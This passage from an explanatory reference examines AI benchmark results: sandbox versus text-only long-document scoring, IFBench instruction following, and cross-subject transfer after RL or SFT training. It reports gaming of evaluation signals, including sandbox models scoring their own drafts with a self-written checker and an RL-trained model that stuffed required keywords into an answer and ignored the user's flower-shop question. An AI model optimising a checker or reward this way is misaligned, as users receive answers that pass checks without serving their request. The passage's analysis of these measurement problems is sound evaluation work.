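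Scores have risen considerably since August 2025, when OpenAI's o3 led with 69%. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*, which uses a revised version of the test, listed Kimi K3 first with 88.7% and Step 5 Preview second with 88.3%. *Long Context Reasoning (AA-LCR)*, from the data company Mercor, lists a best score of 82.8% on the 100 public questions. Mercor's *Long Context Reasoning (AA-LCR) Extended* lists a best score of 74.4% on a version with 89 of Mercor's own questions. The additional questions may be harder, or developers may have trained models on material similar to the public ones.

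In text-only mode, the whole document set is in the prompt, and the model has to find and combine the relevant facts. In Cheng and colleagues' sandbox mode, the documents are files, and the model can answer without reading most of the text. For one question about infringements of competition law in different industries, the model searched the files for the word "infringement", displayed about 40 lines around one of the matches, and then wrote a program to pick out sentences that mentioned both an infringement and an industry.

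Token counts indicate that the models read much less of the documents in the sandbox. DeepSeek used an average of 90,300 tokens per question in text-only mode, nearly all of which must have come from the documents, and 25,400 in the sandbox. Qwen3-Coder's average fell from 102,900 to 12,900. These totals include the instructions and the model's own output, so Qwen3-Coder saw at most about an eighth of the text in the sandbox. Its score fell by only 0.7 percentage points, and DeepSeek's rose by 3.0.

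This result is useful to anyone who pays by the token, and it also means the two scores measure different things. The sandbox score depends on guessing good search terms, recognising a relevant passage and reasoning about short extracts. A model could do all of this well and still lose track of a long conversation, which it can't search unless someone has saved it as a file.

### The document-placement test

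To check whether files help, Cheng and colleagues also ran sandbox mode with the documents in the prompt. The table shows those results next to the text-only scores from their main experiment, all in per cent.

| Model | Text-only, documents in prompt | Sandbox, documents in prompt | Sandbox, documents in files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.5 | 11.9 | 61.8 |
| GPT-5 | 66.3 | 66.3 | 66.8 |
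| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.8 | 16.8 | 63.8 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 52.3 | 61.0 | 58.5 |
| Kimi-K2 | 60.3 | 51.0 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24.6 | 30.5 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.6 | 11.8 | 10.5 |
| Average | 47.6 | 35.6 | 49.6 |

Cheng and colleagues compare the last two columns, where the average rises by 14.0 pp, and conclude that storing documents in the environment brings substantial gains. Nearly all of this rise comes from Claude, which gained 49.9 pp, and DeepSeek, which gained 47.0 pp. The other five models changed by an average of 0.2 pp.

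The comparison also makes the sandbox look far more helpful than it was. Claude already scores 60.5% on questions about long documents when the documents are in the prompt and it has no tools. With the sandbox it scores 61.8%, so the fair gain is 1.3 pp, and the average gain for all seven models is 2.0 pp. Claude's 11.9% comes from an arrangement that nobody would choose if the other two were available.

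The main experiment both gave the models tools and moved the documents out of the prompt, and the table separates the two effects. Qwen3-Coder gained 5.9 percentage points from the tools and lost 6.6 from moving the documents, for a net loss of 0.7. MiniMax gained 8.7 points from the tools and lost 2.5 from the move. Three of the seven models did best when they had both the tools and the full text in the prompt.

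A limit on length may be one reason Claude and DeepSeek did so badly in that condition. In the long-document tests, an entire sandbox attempt had to fit into 131,072 tokens, including the prompt, the model's output and the results of its commands. A document set of average length leaves about 31,700 tokens for everything else, and the legal sets, which average 116,525 tokens, leave fewer than 15,000. Claude's settings allowed it 60,000 tokens of thinking. In text-only mode, the limit covered only the model's output, so Claude could write up to 64,000 tokens on top of the documents. An attempt that fitted in text-only mode could therefore run out of room in the sandbox.

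The limit explains Claude's score better than it explains DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's average use in text-only mode plus its average use in the sandbox with files is 115,700 tokens, which is below the limit. The same sum for Qwen3-Coder is 115,800. Yet with tools and the documents in the prompt, DeepSeek scored 44.0 pp lower than in text-only mode, while Qwen3-Coder scored 5.9 pp higher. Some questions have much longer documents than the average, but DeepSeek would have had to exceed the limit on most questions to fall from 60.8% to 16.8%.

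The instructions may have caused this, because they required the models to derive answers by running code, and a program can't read text that exists only in the prompt. A model that copied the documents into a file to search them would have used up to another 100,000 tokens and hit the limit at once. Alternatively, a model may have answered correctly in its reply without writing the answer to the required file, the only place the scoring program checked. Counting the attempts that hit the limit and those that left no answer file would distinguish these explanations, as would a second run with a limit of, say, 250,000 tokens for models that can handle it.

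Under any of these explanations, the 11.9% is a poor measure of how well Claude understands long documents, because the same model answered 60.5% of the same questions correctly when the text was in its prompt.

### Handling long text through code

Other researchers have done much more with the idea of keeping a long text outside the prompt. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), the text is a variable in a Python session. The model writes code to look at parts of it, and that code can also call a language model on any part. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the main model usually splits the text into pieces, writes a smaller question for each, uses a separate model call to answer each question, and combines the answers.

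This often works better than reading everything at once, because models become less accurate as their context gets longer. On texts longer than 16,384 tokens, GPT-5 did consistently better with the recursive method than without it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also cites a result in which the smaller GPT-5-mini, used recursively, did better than plain GPT-5 on difficult long-text benchmarks, at a lower cost per question.

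With only code to search the text and no calls to a language model, the model can still handle texts longer than its context, and it does better than the other general methods on most of the long-text tests. But on texts where nearly every line matters, Qwen3-Coder had to fall back on keywords. If the task is to count the disappointed customers in 5,000 reviews, a search for "disappointed" will miss a customer who writes only that the kettle broke after a week. With the calls restored, Qwen3-Coder had a language model interpret the lines one by one. On OOLONG-Pairs, one of these dense tests, the recursive method with GPT-5 beat the coding agents Claude Code and OpenCode by a large margin.

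A recursive system that succeeds on a long text has processed every piece of it across separate calls to the model, so its success doesn't show that the model can hold 100,000 tokens in its context and reason across them. This makes no difference to a user with a pile of reports, but it matters to the claim that work in code environments improves a model's understanding of long text, because the improvement may come entirely from how the program divides the task.

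Two benchmarks could help to separate these abilities. *LongBench Pro* (2026) has 1,500 items in English and Chinese, of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, and labels each by whether it requires the full text or only part of it. If a code environment helps mainly on items that need part of the text, search is the likely reason. *100-LongBench* (2025) lets the tester vary the length of the text. Unlike most long-document tests, it measures skill with long text separately from the ability to answer the same sort of question about a short text. A model that had only become better at comparing financial figures would improve at every length.

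### IFBench and the constraints it tests

IFEval, from 2023, used to be the standard test of instruction following. It has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints on the answer, such as a maximum number of sentences or a keyword to include. All the constraints come from 25 templates, and a short Python function can check each one. By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%.

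Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that models had learned the 25 templates rather than the general skill. Developers often generate training examples for instruction following, and at least one had published a method that used IFEval's list of constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues therefore built a new benchmark, IFBench, by writing 58 new constraints and attaching them to 300 unpublished prompts from real chatbot conversations. People checked that each constraint made sense for its prompt.

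Tülu 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute such gaps to overfitting, but they also deliberately chose difficult constraints for IFBench, such as requiring two statements for every question in the answer. Some of the gap of 53.5 percentage points must come from this extra difficulty.

The IFBench paper also introduced 29 training constraints and used them, together with IFEval's, for RL, with rewards from the same kind of checking function. This training raised an earlier version of Tülu 3 from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. The training and test constraints overlapped slightly. One training constraint, to place a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence, appears in IFBench in almost the same words. Several others resemble test constraints, such as including one palindrome in training and ten in the test.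 Most of the improvement was probably still on constraints that the model had not practised, because the gains covered counting, formatting and the choice of words.

The 58 constraints have been public for more than a year, so later models may have trained on them. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* ranked Grok 4.3 first at 83.3%.

High scores on other benchmarks don't guarantee a high score on IFBench. Ai2 (2026), the institute where several of IFBench's creators work, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 ranked near the top of Artificial Analysis's overall index in May 2026, yet the leading Claude models scored only 54.3–58.6% on IFBench. This is good evidence of discriminant validity, since IFBench evidently measures something the overall index mostly doesn't. In the same article, Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis says that developers invest in training for coding and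 tool use because the gains tend to carry over to other tasks, but that instruction following rarely improves as a by-product.

That counts against the simplest form of the claim that training on code makes models better at everything. Epoch AI has found that Claude models do better on software benchmarks than their overall level would predict, so if training on code reliably improved instruction following, Claude models would probably show it. The evidence is only a comparison between companies, whose training differs in many other ways.

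### The equal-length sentences

The medieval history task from the start of this reference uses one of IFBench's 58 constraints. In Cheng and colleagues' record of the attempt, the model's first three sentences had 90, 95 and 91 characters, and two shared the word "the". The model then wrote sentence patterns on three themes (politics, religion and law) and a program that combined them in every way. The program found 363 combinations in which the lengths matched and no word appeared twice.

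Following this instruction requires a model to understand the request, write suitable sentences, notice when a draft fails and find one that doesn't. The code environment helps with the last two. Without it, a model has trouble even counting characters, because it processes text as tokens of several characters each, and it gets very few tries. If each sentence's length were equally likely to take any of ten values, three sentences would match in about one draft in 100. A careful writer who couldn't count would then nearly always fail, while a program that tried 10,000 combinations would find about 100 matches.

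A text-only model that fails this task may have understood and attempted exactly what the user asked. A model that passes in the sandbox may be no more willing to follow instructions, because it has written its own version of the function that will score its answer and revised the answer until that function returned a pass. The sandbox score on such items therefore measures how well a model can search for an answer and check it, as well as whether it understands the instruction and is willing to follow it.

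This affects the whole benchmark, because Pyatkin and colleagues kept only constraints that were easy to pair with a Python function. A model with Python can in principle check any of the 58. Few tests of instruction following could favour a code environment more. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 59.3% to 72.0% with the sandbox, which fits the idea that a model that programs well can use scripts to make up for a weakness in precise writing.

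The sandbox can also help in a less interesting way, by keeping remarks such as "Here are your sentences" out of the answer. Models in sandbox mode write their final answer to a file that should contain nothing else. Such a remark would break a rule about the first word or the number of sentences. But Cheng and colleagues used IFBench's loose scoring, which accepts an answer if it passes without its first or last line or some of its formatting, so this effect probably explains only a little of the gain.

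The checks for length and repetition don't test whether the sentences are true, well written or really about medieval history. A program that fills in templates might produce a clumsy paragraph and still get full marks.

### Instructions that no script can check

Most people's instructions include something a short program can't verify, such as a request to sound sympathetic or to explain a contract to a teenager. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that testing only checkable constraints is a limitation and makes some of the constraints seem contrived.

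Their own results show that a model can get better at following one kind of instruction while getting worse at the other. After RL on checkable constraints, the Tülu model gained 19.1 pp on IFBench, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the general quality of answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. GPT-4.1 also rated how well the answers dealt with the user's request apart from the constraint, and it gave higher ratings to those from before the training. In one extreme case, a user asked how a flower shop should set its prices and wanted certain words in the answer. The trained model repeated the required words over and over in bold and never mentioned flowers.

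The reward caused the problem, not the checkable constraints themselves. When Pyatkin and colleagues added a second reward for general quality, the AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell back to 30%. A rise in IFBench alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has become better at doing what people ask.

Several tests use a language model as a judge to cover instructions that code can't check. InFoBench breaks 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no requirements, some of which concern content. FollowBench adds constraints step by step, including constraints on style and on the situation described in the prompt. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses FollowBench, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, to test whether training carries over to instructions that code can't check. *LIFT* (2026) adds constraints that apply to only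 part of an answer, such as one paragraph. Language-model judges make mistakes and may prefer a particular style.

Cheng and colleagues' evidence on instruction following comes from IFBench alone. Running any of these other tests in both modes would show whether the sandbox still helps when the model can't write the checker itself. It may help less, since the gains in their experiment were largest where a program could do part of the work.

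### Controls for each kind of test

Any comparison between two models needs the same tools, instructions and limits for both, because these can change scores a great deal. EconoTimes (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract puzzles, in the standard harness of the organisation that runs the test, and 99.9% through a different adapter. If the two scores had come from an old model and a new one, a reader could have credited the new model with a gain of 37.2 percentage points that came from the harness.

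To test a claim about training, the experimenter should score the model before and after training, both with the sandbox and with text only, which gives four scores. If only the sandbox score rises, the model has probably learned to use the computer better. If the text-only score rises too, it is more plausible that the model's reasoning improved, although better formatting or longer answers could also explain the gain.

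For mathematics, the text-only retest should include some proof problems at a level where the model sometimes succeeds. A tester with only short-answer problems can still read a sample of the correct solutions and count how many reached the answer by trying cases. Pantone's reading of a single solution revealed more about Astra's method than the model's score of 97.6% did.

For long documents, the experimenter should test the model with tools, once with the text in the prompt and once with the text in files, and set the token limit high enough that neither version reaches it. The baseline should be the model's best result without tools. Testing questions that depend on the full text, along with short versions of the same questions, would show whether the gain comes from search, better handling of long text or better reasoning in general.

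For instruction following, an experimenter could use a program to check each of the text-only model's drafts and report whether it passed, then let the model retry as many times as it tests drafts when it has the sandbox. If this closed most of the gap, feedback and repeated attempts would explain most of the gain. The same models should also answer prompts that constrain tone, audience and content, with the answers graded by people or a language model that can't tell which ones came from the sandbox.

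## Transfer of reasoning: training on one subject and testing on others

A rise in a model's text-only mathematics score after training on code could reflect better reasoning or only better formatting. Something other than the code may also have caused the gain, as covered under the fourth premise. Researchers have studied these possibilities mostly by having the model answer one question in a single response, without tools.

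### Finished models and controlled experiments

The quickest way to look for transfer is to compare existing models trained on one subject with the models they started from. Each comparison measures the effect of a developer's whole training procedure and can't isolate the effect of the subject, because developers also use different problems, algorithms, settings and lengths of training.

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares many models in this way. Three of them, DeepScaleR, STILL-3 and Open-RS3, started from the same model of 1.5 billion parameters and were trained with RL on mathematics alone. Outside mathematics, their scores changed by +1.7, −1.3 and −0.3 percentage points respectively. Neither the starting model nor the training subject can explain why one improved and the other two got slightly worse.

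A controlled experiment avoids this by training copies of one model on different subjects with the same algorithm, settings and number of problems. Hu and colleagues did both kinds of study.

### Eighteen finished models

For the comparison of finished models, they searched the model-sharing site Hugging Face for popular reasoning models, kept those trained with RL on published data, and added larger and smaller versions of some, for a total of 18 models. Of the 16 benchmarks, four were in mathematics, seven in programming and five in what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning. Those five were two in medicine, one in law, one in finance and one on checking statements against tables.

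They combined the benchmarks in each area as follows:

Δ = Σ N × R × (score after RL − score before RL) ÷ Σ N × R

N is the number of problems in a benchmark, and R is the number of times each model attempted them. Large benchmarks therefore have the most influence on the result. GSM8K, with 1,319 school problems, makes up about 45% of the mathematics result, although the model attempted the much smaller AIME and AMC competitions 16 times each.

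On average, the 18 models gained 2.87 percentage points (pp) in the areas they were trained on and lost 3.19 pp elsewhere. Results varied widely, with in-domain changes from −26.0 to +30.1 pp and out-of-domain changes from −27.9 to +24.3 pp. Ten models improved in-domain and six improved out-of-domain. The largest loss counted as in-domain was for a model trained for chat, although none of the 16 benchmarks tests chat.

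### Absolute Zero and the form of the answers

The most extreme results come from Absolute Zero, a family of models trained on programming problems they generate themselves. The version with 7 billion parameters gained 30.12 pp in programming and lost 23.31 pp elsewhere. The 14-billion version gained 25.01 pp in programming and 24.34 pp elsewhere. The scores on individual benchmarks suggest an explanation other than the method badly damaging one model's general reasoning and greatly improving the other's. The table gives these scores in per cent, before and after RL.

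| Benchmark | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (short programs) | 67.3 → 56.0 | 0.5 → 76.8 | 5.0 → 81.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 43.4 → 42.4 | 11.4 → 80.1 | 24.5 → 8.3 |
| TabFact (is a statement true of a table?) | 46.0 → 53.9 | 22.8 → 76.1 | 4.3 → 64.7 |
| LegalBench (law) | 15.9 → 20.0 | 61.7 → 17.5 | 4.0 → 10.7 |

Before RL, the smallest model solved 67.3% of the beginner programming problems in MBPP, while the two larger models, from the same family of programming models, solved 0.5% and 5.0%. The larger models are unlikely to have been that much worse at programming. On TabFact, the 14B model got 4.3% of the questions right, although guessing would get about half. It must often have failed to give an answer that the scoring program could parse.

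Much of the apparent gain could therefore come from learning to write readable answers, and the 7B model's collapse on LegalBench could come from writing fewer of them. Hu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but counting the unreadable answers before and after training would test it. Until someone does this, neither the 24-point gain nor the 23-point loss is good evidence about reasoning.

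Excluding the three Absolute Zero models reduces the mean in-domain gain from 2.9 percentage points to 0.2 and increases the mean loss in other domains from 3.2 points to 4.1. The finished models show little sign of broad transfer, but they are also poor evidence that RL works well in the domains it trains on.

### One model trained on three subjects

In their controlled experiment, Hu and colleagues used RL to train three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, one on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge-intensive reasoning. Each copy was trained for one pass over 40,000 problems. No copy improved significantly on the combined tests from the two areas it had not trained in, and the mathematics and code copies got significantly worse on them.

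Those totals depend on how many problems each benchmark has. In the table, every benchmark counts equally. Scores are in per cent, and in-domain results are in bold.

| RL training on | Mathematics | Code | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 21.3 | 53.0 |
| Mathematics | **66.7** | 23.1 | 51.6 |
| Code | 62.7 | **21.6** | 52.2 |
| Knowledge | 65.5 | 20.5 | **50.3** |

Mathematics training raised the equally weighted average of the code benchmarks by 1.8 percentage points, more than code training did. The average for code training obscures large changes in opposite directions. Scores rose by 14.1 points on BigCodeBench but fell by 12.2 points on HumanEval, which also consists of short programming tasks.

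Hu and colleagues report a fall of 1.81 pp outside mathematics after mathematics training, but scores rose on 8 of the 12 non-mathematics benchmarks, and their plain average rose by 0.5 pp. The only falls larger than 0.3 pp were 7.3 pp in finance and 2.8 pp on one of the medical tests. The finance score also fell by 4.8 pp after code training and by 10.6 pp after knowledge training. Something common to all three runs may therefore be responsible, such as a change in how the model presents its answers.

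Training on knowledge questions did not even help on the knowledge benchmarks. The model's reward on its training questions rose by 71%, so it learned something from them. Law, medicine and finance may have too little in common for training on a mixture of such questions to improve results in each.

Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics run with another RL algorithm and again found a loss outside mathematics, this time of 1.27 pp. Longer training widened the gap between mathematics and the rest from 2.1 pp after 100 steps to 6.2 pp after 1,200. But when they started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the model gained a statistically significant 1.41 pp outside mathematics. Its score on the medical test MedQA rose from 20.1% to 53.5%. Training on mathematics problems would not have added medical knowledge, so the model most likely already knew the answers and became better at giving them. Its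 MBPP score fell from 56.1% to 39.5%.

### Structured and unstructured reasoning

Hu and colleagues explain their results by dividing reasoning into two kinds. Structured reasoning, as in a proof or a program, follows definite logical steps and uses an exact notation. Unstructured reasoning has no fixed sequence of steps. A lawyer reading a contract, for example, has to interpret vague wording, find the relevant clauses and weigh conflicting evidence. On this account, practice in one structured subject helps in another but helps little in law or medicine.

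To test the idea, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 of the benchmark tasks and GPT-4o label each step of its reasoning as planning, calculation, checking and so on. They then compared how often each kind of step occurred in two areas, using a measure called the Jeffreys divergence:

J = Σ (p − q) × ln(p ÷ q)

Here p and q are the shares of one kind of step in the two areas, and the sum covers all kinds of step. If planning makes up 20% of the steps in one area and 10% in the other, planning adds 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07, to the sum. Two areas with identical shares have a divergence of zero. The divergence was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge, and 0.69 between code and knowledge.

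This agrees with the theory, but the same measure also gives an average of 0.19 between pairs of knowledge benchmarks. That makes two knowledge benchmarks about as similar as mathematics and code, yet training on knowledge questions did not carry over to the knowledge benchmarks. The similarity of the steps therefore can't fully explain the transfer. Reasoning in law and in medicine, for example, may involve similar amounts of planning and checking, but the knowledge needed to plan or check is quite different.

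Transfer between mathematics and code is also less even than the theory suggests. Among the finished models trained only on code, Hu and colleagues report an average gain of 15.44 pp in mathematics, larger than the 9.49 pp gain in code. But only two of these five models improved on GSM8K, including the 7B Absolute Zero model, which rose from 11.4% to 80.1%. In the controlled experiment, mathematics training helped with code, but code training did not help with mathematics, which weakens the case for using code to improve reasoning in general.

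### Does code help a model that can already follow instructions?

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, ran a similar experiment with larger models and found that the effect of code training depended on which model they started from. They used two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a base version that had only been pre-trained and an instruct version that had also learned to follow requests. After RL on 12,000 programming problems, the scores in per cent were as follows:

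| Test | Base, before | Base, after | Instruct, before | Instruct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 56.4 | 50.8 | 69.0 | 72.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| Countdown (reach a target number) | 1.1 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 22.6 |
| Knights and Knaves (who is lying?) | 17.9 | 13.9 | 10.1 | 17.6 |
| Zebra (logic-grid puzzles) | 0.3 | 31.2 | 31.5 | 32.1 |

The instruct model improved on four of the five tests, though its gain on AIME was one problem out of 30. The base model got worse on four. Li and colleagues examined its output and found that it had picked up the rigid form of the programming problems and no longer presented its answers to other questions consistently. It therefore lost some points because the scoring program could not extract its answers, rather than because its mathematics had worsened.

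The base model's one gain, on Zebra, has a similar explanation. Every kind of RL in the study (mathematics, code or puzzles) raised its score from 0.3% to at least 18%, while the instruct model scored 31.5% before RL. The same pattern would appear if RL had only taught the base model to fill in an answer grid.

Li and colleagues also tested how the template, the standard text that surrounds each question, affects scores. They trained the instruct model on Knights and Knaves puzzles and tested it on MATH-500 with three templates. It scored 73.2% with the template used in training, but only 3.2% and 1.8% with the other two. This difference of about 70 points is far larger than any effect that training on one subject had on another in the experiment.

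Templates may also explain a conflict between the two studies. The average code score fell in all six mathematics runs by Li and colleagues, whereas mathematics training helped with code in the experiment by Hu and colleagues. One base model in the six runs improved from 70.1% to 82.0% on HumanEval but dropped from 64.8% to 39.2% on MBPP. Both tests ask for short Python functions, so a real change in programming ability should have moved the two scores in the same direction. The MBPP prompts contained three worked examples, while the HumanEval prompts had none. In the template test, a base model trained on puzzles scored from 3.0% to 64.4% on MBPP when only the template changed.

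### Six subjects and what pre-training covered

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) added science, logic, tables and simulation (here, predicting a program's output without running it). They took two base models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and trained a separate copy of each on 3,000 problems from each subject.

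Mathematics, code and science scores rose after training on other subjects. Logic, simulation and table scores rose substantially only after training on the same subject. The patterns were very similar for both model sizes. Simulation questions consist of program code, but practice in writing programs helped the models little in predicting what a program would do.

Like *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how much of each subject was in the models' pre-training data. Scores on the easier tests, MATH-500 and HumanEval, also improved readily after training on other subjects, while scores on the harder ones, AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench, improved much less. If practice in one subject built a general skill at hard reasoning, one would expect scores on the harder tests to improve readily too.

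They took some care over the form of answers. For instance, they continued each run until its scores levelled off, so that any early gain from learning the instructions would be complete. But for each run they reported the checkpoint with the best average over the test tasks, which favours checkpoints that happened to do well on those tasks.

The difficulty of the training problems also affected transfer. Compared with training on an unfiltered mathematics set, training on harder problems raised the AIME 2024 score by 5.9 percentage points but lowered the HumanEval score by 9.2 points. Choosing problems for the best mathematics score may therefore weaken the model in other subjects. Training on a mixture of all six subjects worked about as well for each subject as training on that subject alone, or better. The mixture had 18,000 problems, with as many from each subject as the single-subject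 runs used, so this is evidence that adding other subjects did not reduce performance on any of them.

### The Transferability Index

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, proposed a single number for how far a gain in mathematics carries over. For a group of tests, they average the relative gains:

ΔR = mean of (score after − score before) ÷ score before

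The Transferability Index divides the result for another group of tests by the result for mathematics:

index = 100 × ΔR(other group) ÷ ΔR(mathematics)

If mathematics scores improved, a positive index means that the other scores rose too. In their main experiment, Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base with RL on mathematics only. The table shows the four mathematics tests, followed by four tests that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a passage (CoQA) and following simple instructions (IFEval).

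| Test | Before (%) | After RL (%) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 55.7 | +328% |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 38.0 | +309% |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | +45% |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 33.8 | +21% |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 28.2 | +182% |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 74.0 | +9% |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 70.0 | +1% |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 40.7 | +14% |

The mean relative gain is 175.9% in mathematics and 51.6% on the other four tests, so the index is 100 × 51.6 ÷ 175.9, or 29.3. Most of the index comes from CoQA, where a rise of 18 points from a very low score is a relative gain of 182%. Without CoQA, the index would be 4.6.

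The index can also rank models in the wrong order. Huan and colleagues used SFT to train two more copies, one on solutions that a larger model had written with long reasoning and one on solutions it had written without. The first copy lost 65% in relative terms on the four non-reasoning tests, and the second lost 45%. But the second had the worse index, at −250.2 compared with −41.2, because the index divides by the gain in mathematics, which was only 18% for the second copy and 157% for the first. Readers therefore need to see the gains as well as the index.

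The gains after RL show transfer, because the model's LiveCodeBench score rose from 29.7% to 40.6% without any programming problems in the training. Both SFT copies fell below 24%. Instruction following stayed almost the same after RL but fell from 69.2% to about 42% after SFT. Huan and colleagues saw the same contrast between RL and SFT in more than 20 finished models.

The format of the answers also complicates this result. On HaluEval, where the model has to judge whether a text contains invented facts, the SFT copies scored 2.3% and 3.3%, far below what guessing yes or no would score. They had probably stopped giving short answers that the scoring program recognised, which is a real defect for a user but is different from having lost the knowledge.

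### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) had already stated the contrast between the two methods in the title of their January 2025 paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and then changed the rules for the test. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule. The table gives success rates for the card game and the share of correct steps for navigation, in per cent.

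| Test with changed rules | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

RL improved every score, while SFT lowered them all. But changing the king's value is a much smaller change than switching subjects, so these results can't show that RL on code would help with law. RL also depended on SFT here, because the "before" model had already been through some. When Chu and colleagues skipped that stage in the card game, RL failed completely because the model's answers were too disorganised to earn rewards.

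Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, looked into why SFT failed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B by SFT on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, with the commands up, down, left and right. The model solved 98% of the puzzles with these commands, but none when the prompt replaced them with numbers or letters. When the prompt gave numbers but the puzzle accepted only the original words, it solved 93%. The model could still play, but it kept using the original commands despite the new instructions because the instructions had never varied in training.

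Varying the command names during training fixed this. The model then solved between 84% and 92% of puzzles whose command names had not appeared in training. To improve results on harder puzzles too, the examples had to include written reasoning. On a larger grid with two boxes, success rose from 19% with plain answers to 40% with varied prompts and reasoning, compared with 10% for the RL-trained model. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites several other studies in which models trained without written reasoning generalised poorly.

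SFT's advantage over RL is less clear than it appears from these numbers. Lin and colleagues used reasoning written by a model that had already been trained with RL on the same task, so their SFT partly passed on what that model had learned through RL. Their RL comparison was also weak in places. The Llama model trained with RL solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles, so it had not learned even the training task well.

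### Matching the data

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, asked whether earlier comparisons with RL had given SFT enough data. In their RL runs, the model made eight attempts at each mathematics problem, while a typical SFT set contains one solution per problem. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with each method and tested it on twelve sets of questions outside mathematics.

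RL raised the average on these from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per problem did worse than RL. SFT came close to RL when trained on as many correct solutions as RL had produced, about 39,000. It did about as well as RL when trained on as many attempts in total, about 138,000 including the wrong ones. Wrong attempts may help because many of their steps are still correct.

Solutions from the RL-trained copy of the same model gave better transfer than those from the stronger Qwen3-14B. With the full amount of data, the best mixture took 90% from the RL-trained copy and 10% from Qwen3-14B, and it did better than RL. As in the Sokoban experiment, this kind of SFT requires running RL first.

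Much of the transfer from mathematics may not have been reasoning. Before training, the model scored 9.2% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, about what guessing would give. RL on mathematics raised this to 45.7%. Some SFT models scored around 1%, well below guessing, which again suggests unreadable answers. MMLU-Pro and two other tests with very low starting scores account for about 8 of the 10 points that RL added to the average across twelve tests. Scores on two of the others, C-Eval and GroundCocoa, rose by 3.5 and 0.1 points respectively.

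The slogan therefore overstates the difference between the two methods. SFT can generalise well when the prompts vary and there are enough examples that include reasoning. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that a model is more likely to lose other abilities after SFT on a modest number of another model's solutions than after RL on the same problems. One plausible reason is that RL trains a model on its own attempts and so changes it less. Huan and colleagues found smaller shifts in the internal states and word choices of their RL model. The results of Hou and colleagues also fit this explanation, since solutions from a close relative of the model transferred best.

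Developers of code environments therefore can't count on RL to produce transfer, and a failure to transfer after SFT may be due to the examples. Training on code did not help mathematics in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, helped a 7-billion-parameter instruct model a little, and hurt the base version of that same model. Training on mathematics has a better record of helping with code than the reverse, and neither has reliably improved performance in law, medicine or finance. These results provide little evidence about whether agents' habits, such as testing a guess or recovering from an error, carry over, because single answers give those habits little chance to appear.

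### Small models and older ones

The models in these experiments have 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and most of the starting models date from 2024 or 2025. Even Hou and colleagues, in 2026, used models with 7 and 8 billion. There is little evidence on whether model size affects transfer. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found much the same pattern at 7 and 32 billion. Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models do not transfer better, but they compare only four families. One of these is Absolute Zero, and another switches its starting model from Llama to Qwen at larger sizes.

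Larger and newer models may behave differently because they are better at following instructions about the form of an answer, so they have less to gain from learning it and are less likely to lose it. That would remove many of the largest gains and losses reported here and make any change in reasoning easier to see. But these models have usually been trained on many subjects already, so it is harder to find one that is new to them.

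A replication at that scale would need to start from a model that already gives readable answers, train separate copies on code and on other subjects, and report the share of unreadable answers next to every score. It should also test each copy with more than one template. If code training still raised scores in law or medicine, the form of the answers would be an unlikely explanation for the gain.

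## Transfer of working habits: training agents in sandboxes, repositories and office tools

Unlike models that answer a question in a single response, agents routinely have to recover from failed commands and remember which files they have already read. If practice in a code environment teaches something general, it may be working habits, such as checking a result before moving on. Single-answer tests would mostly miss these habits. Several groups have trained agents on one kind of work and tested them on another, with conflicting results.

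### Reading tasks with the documents in files

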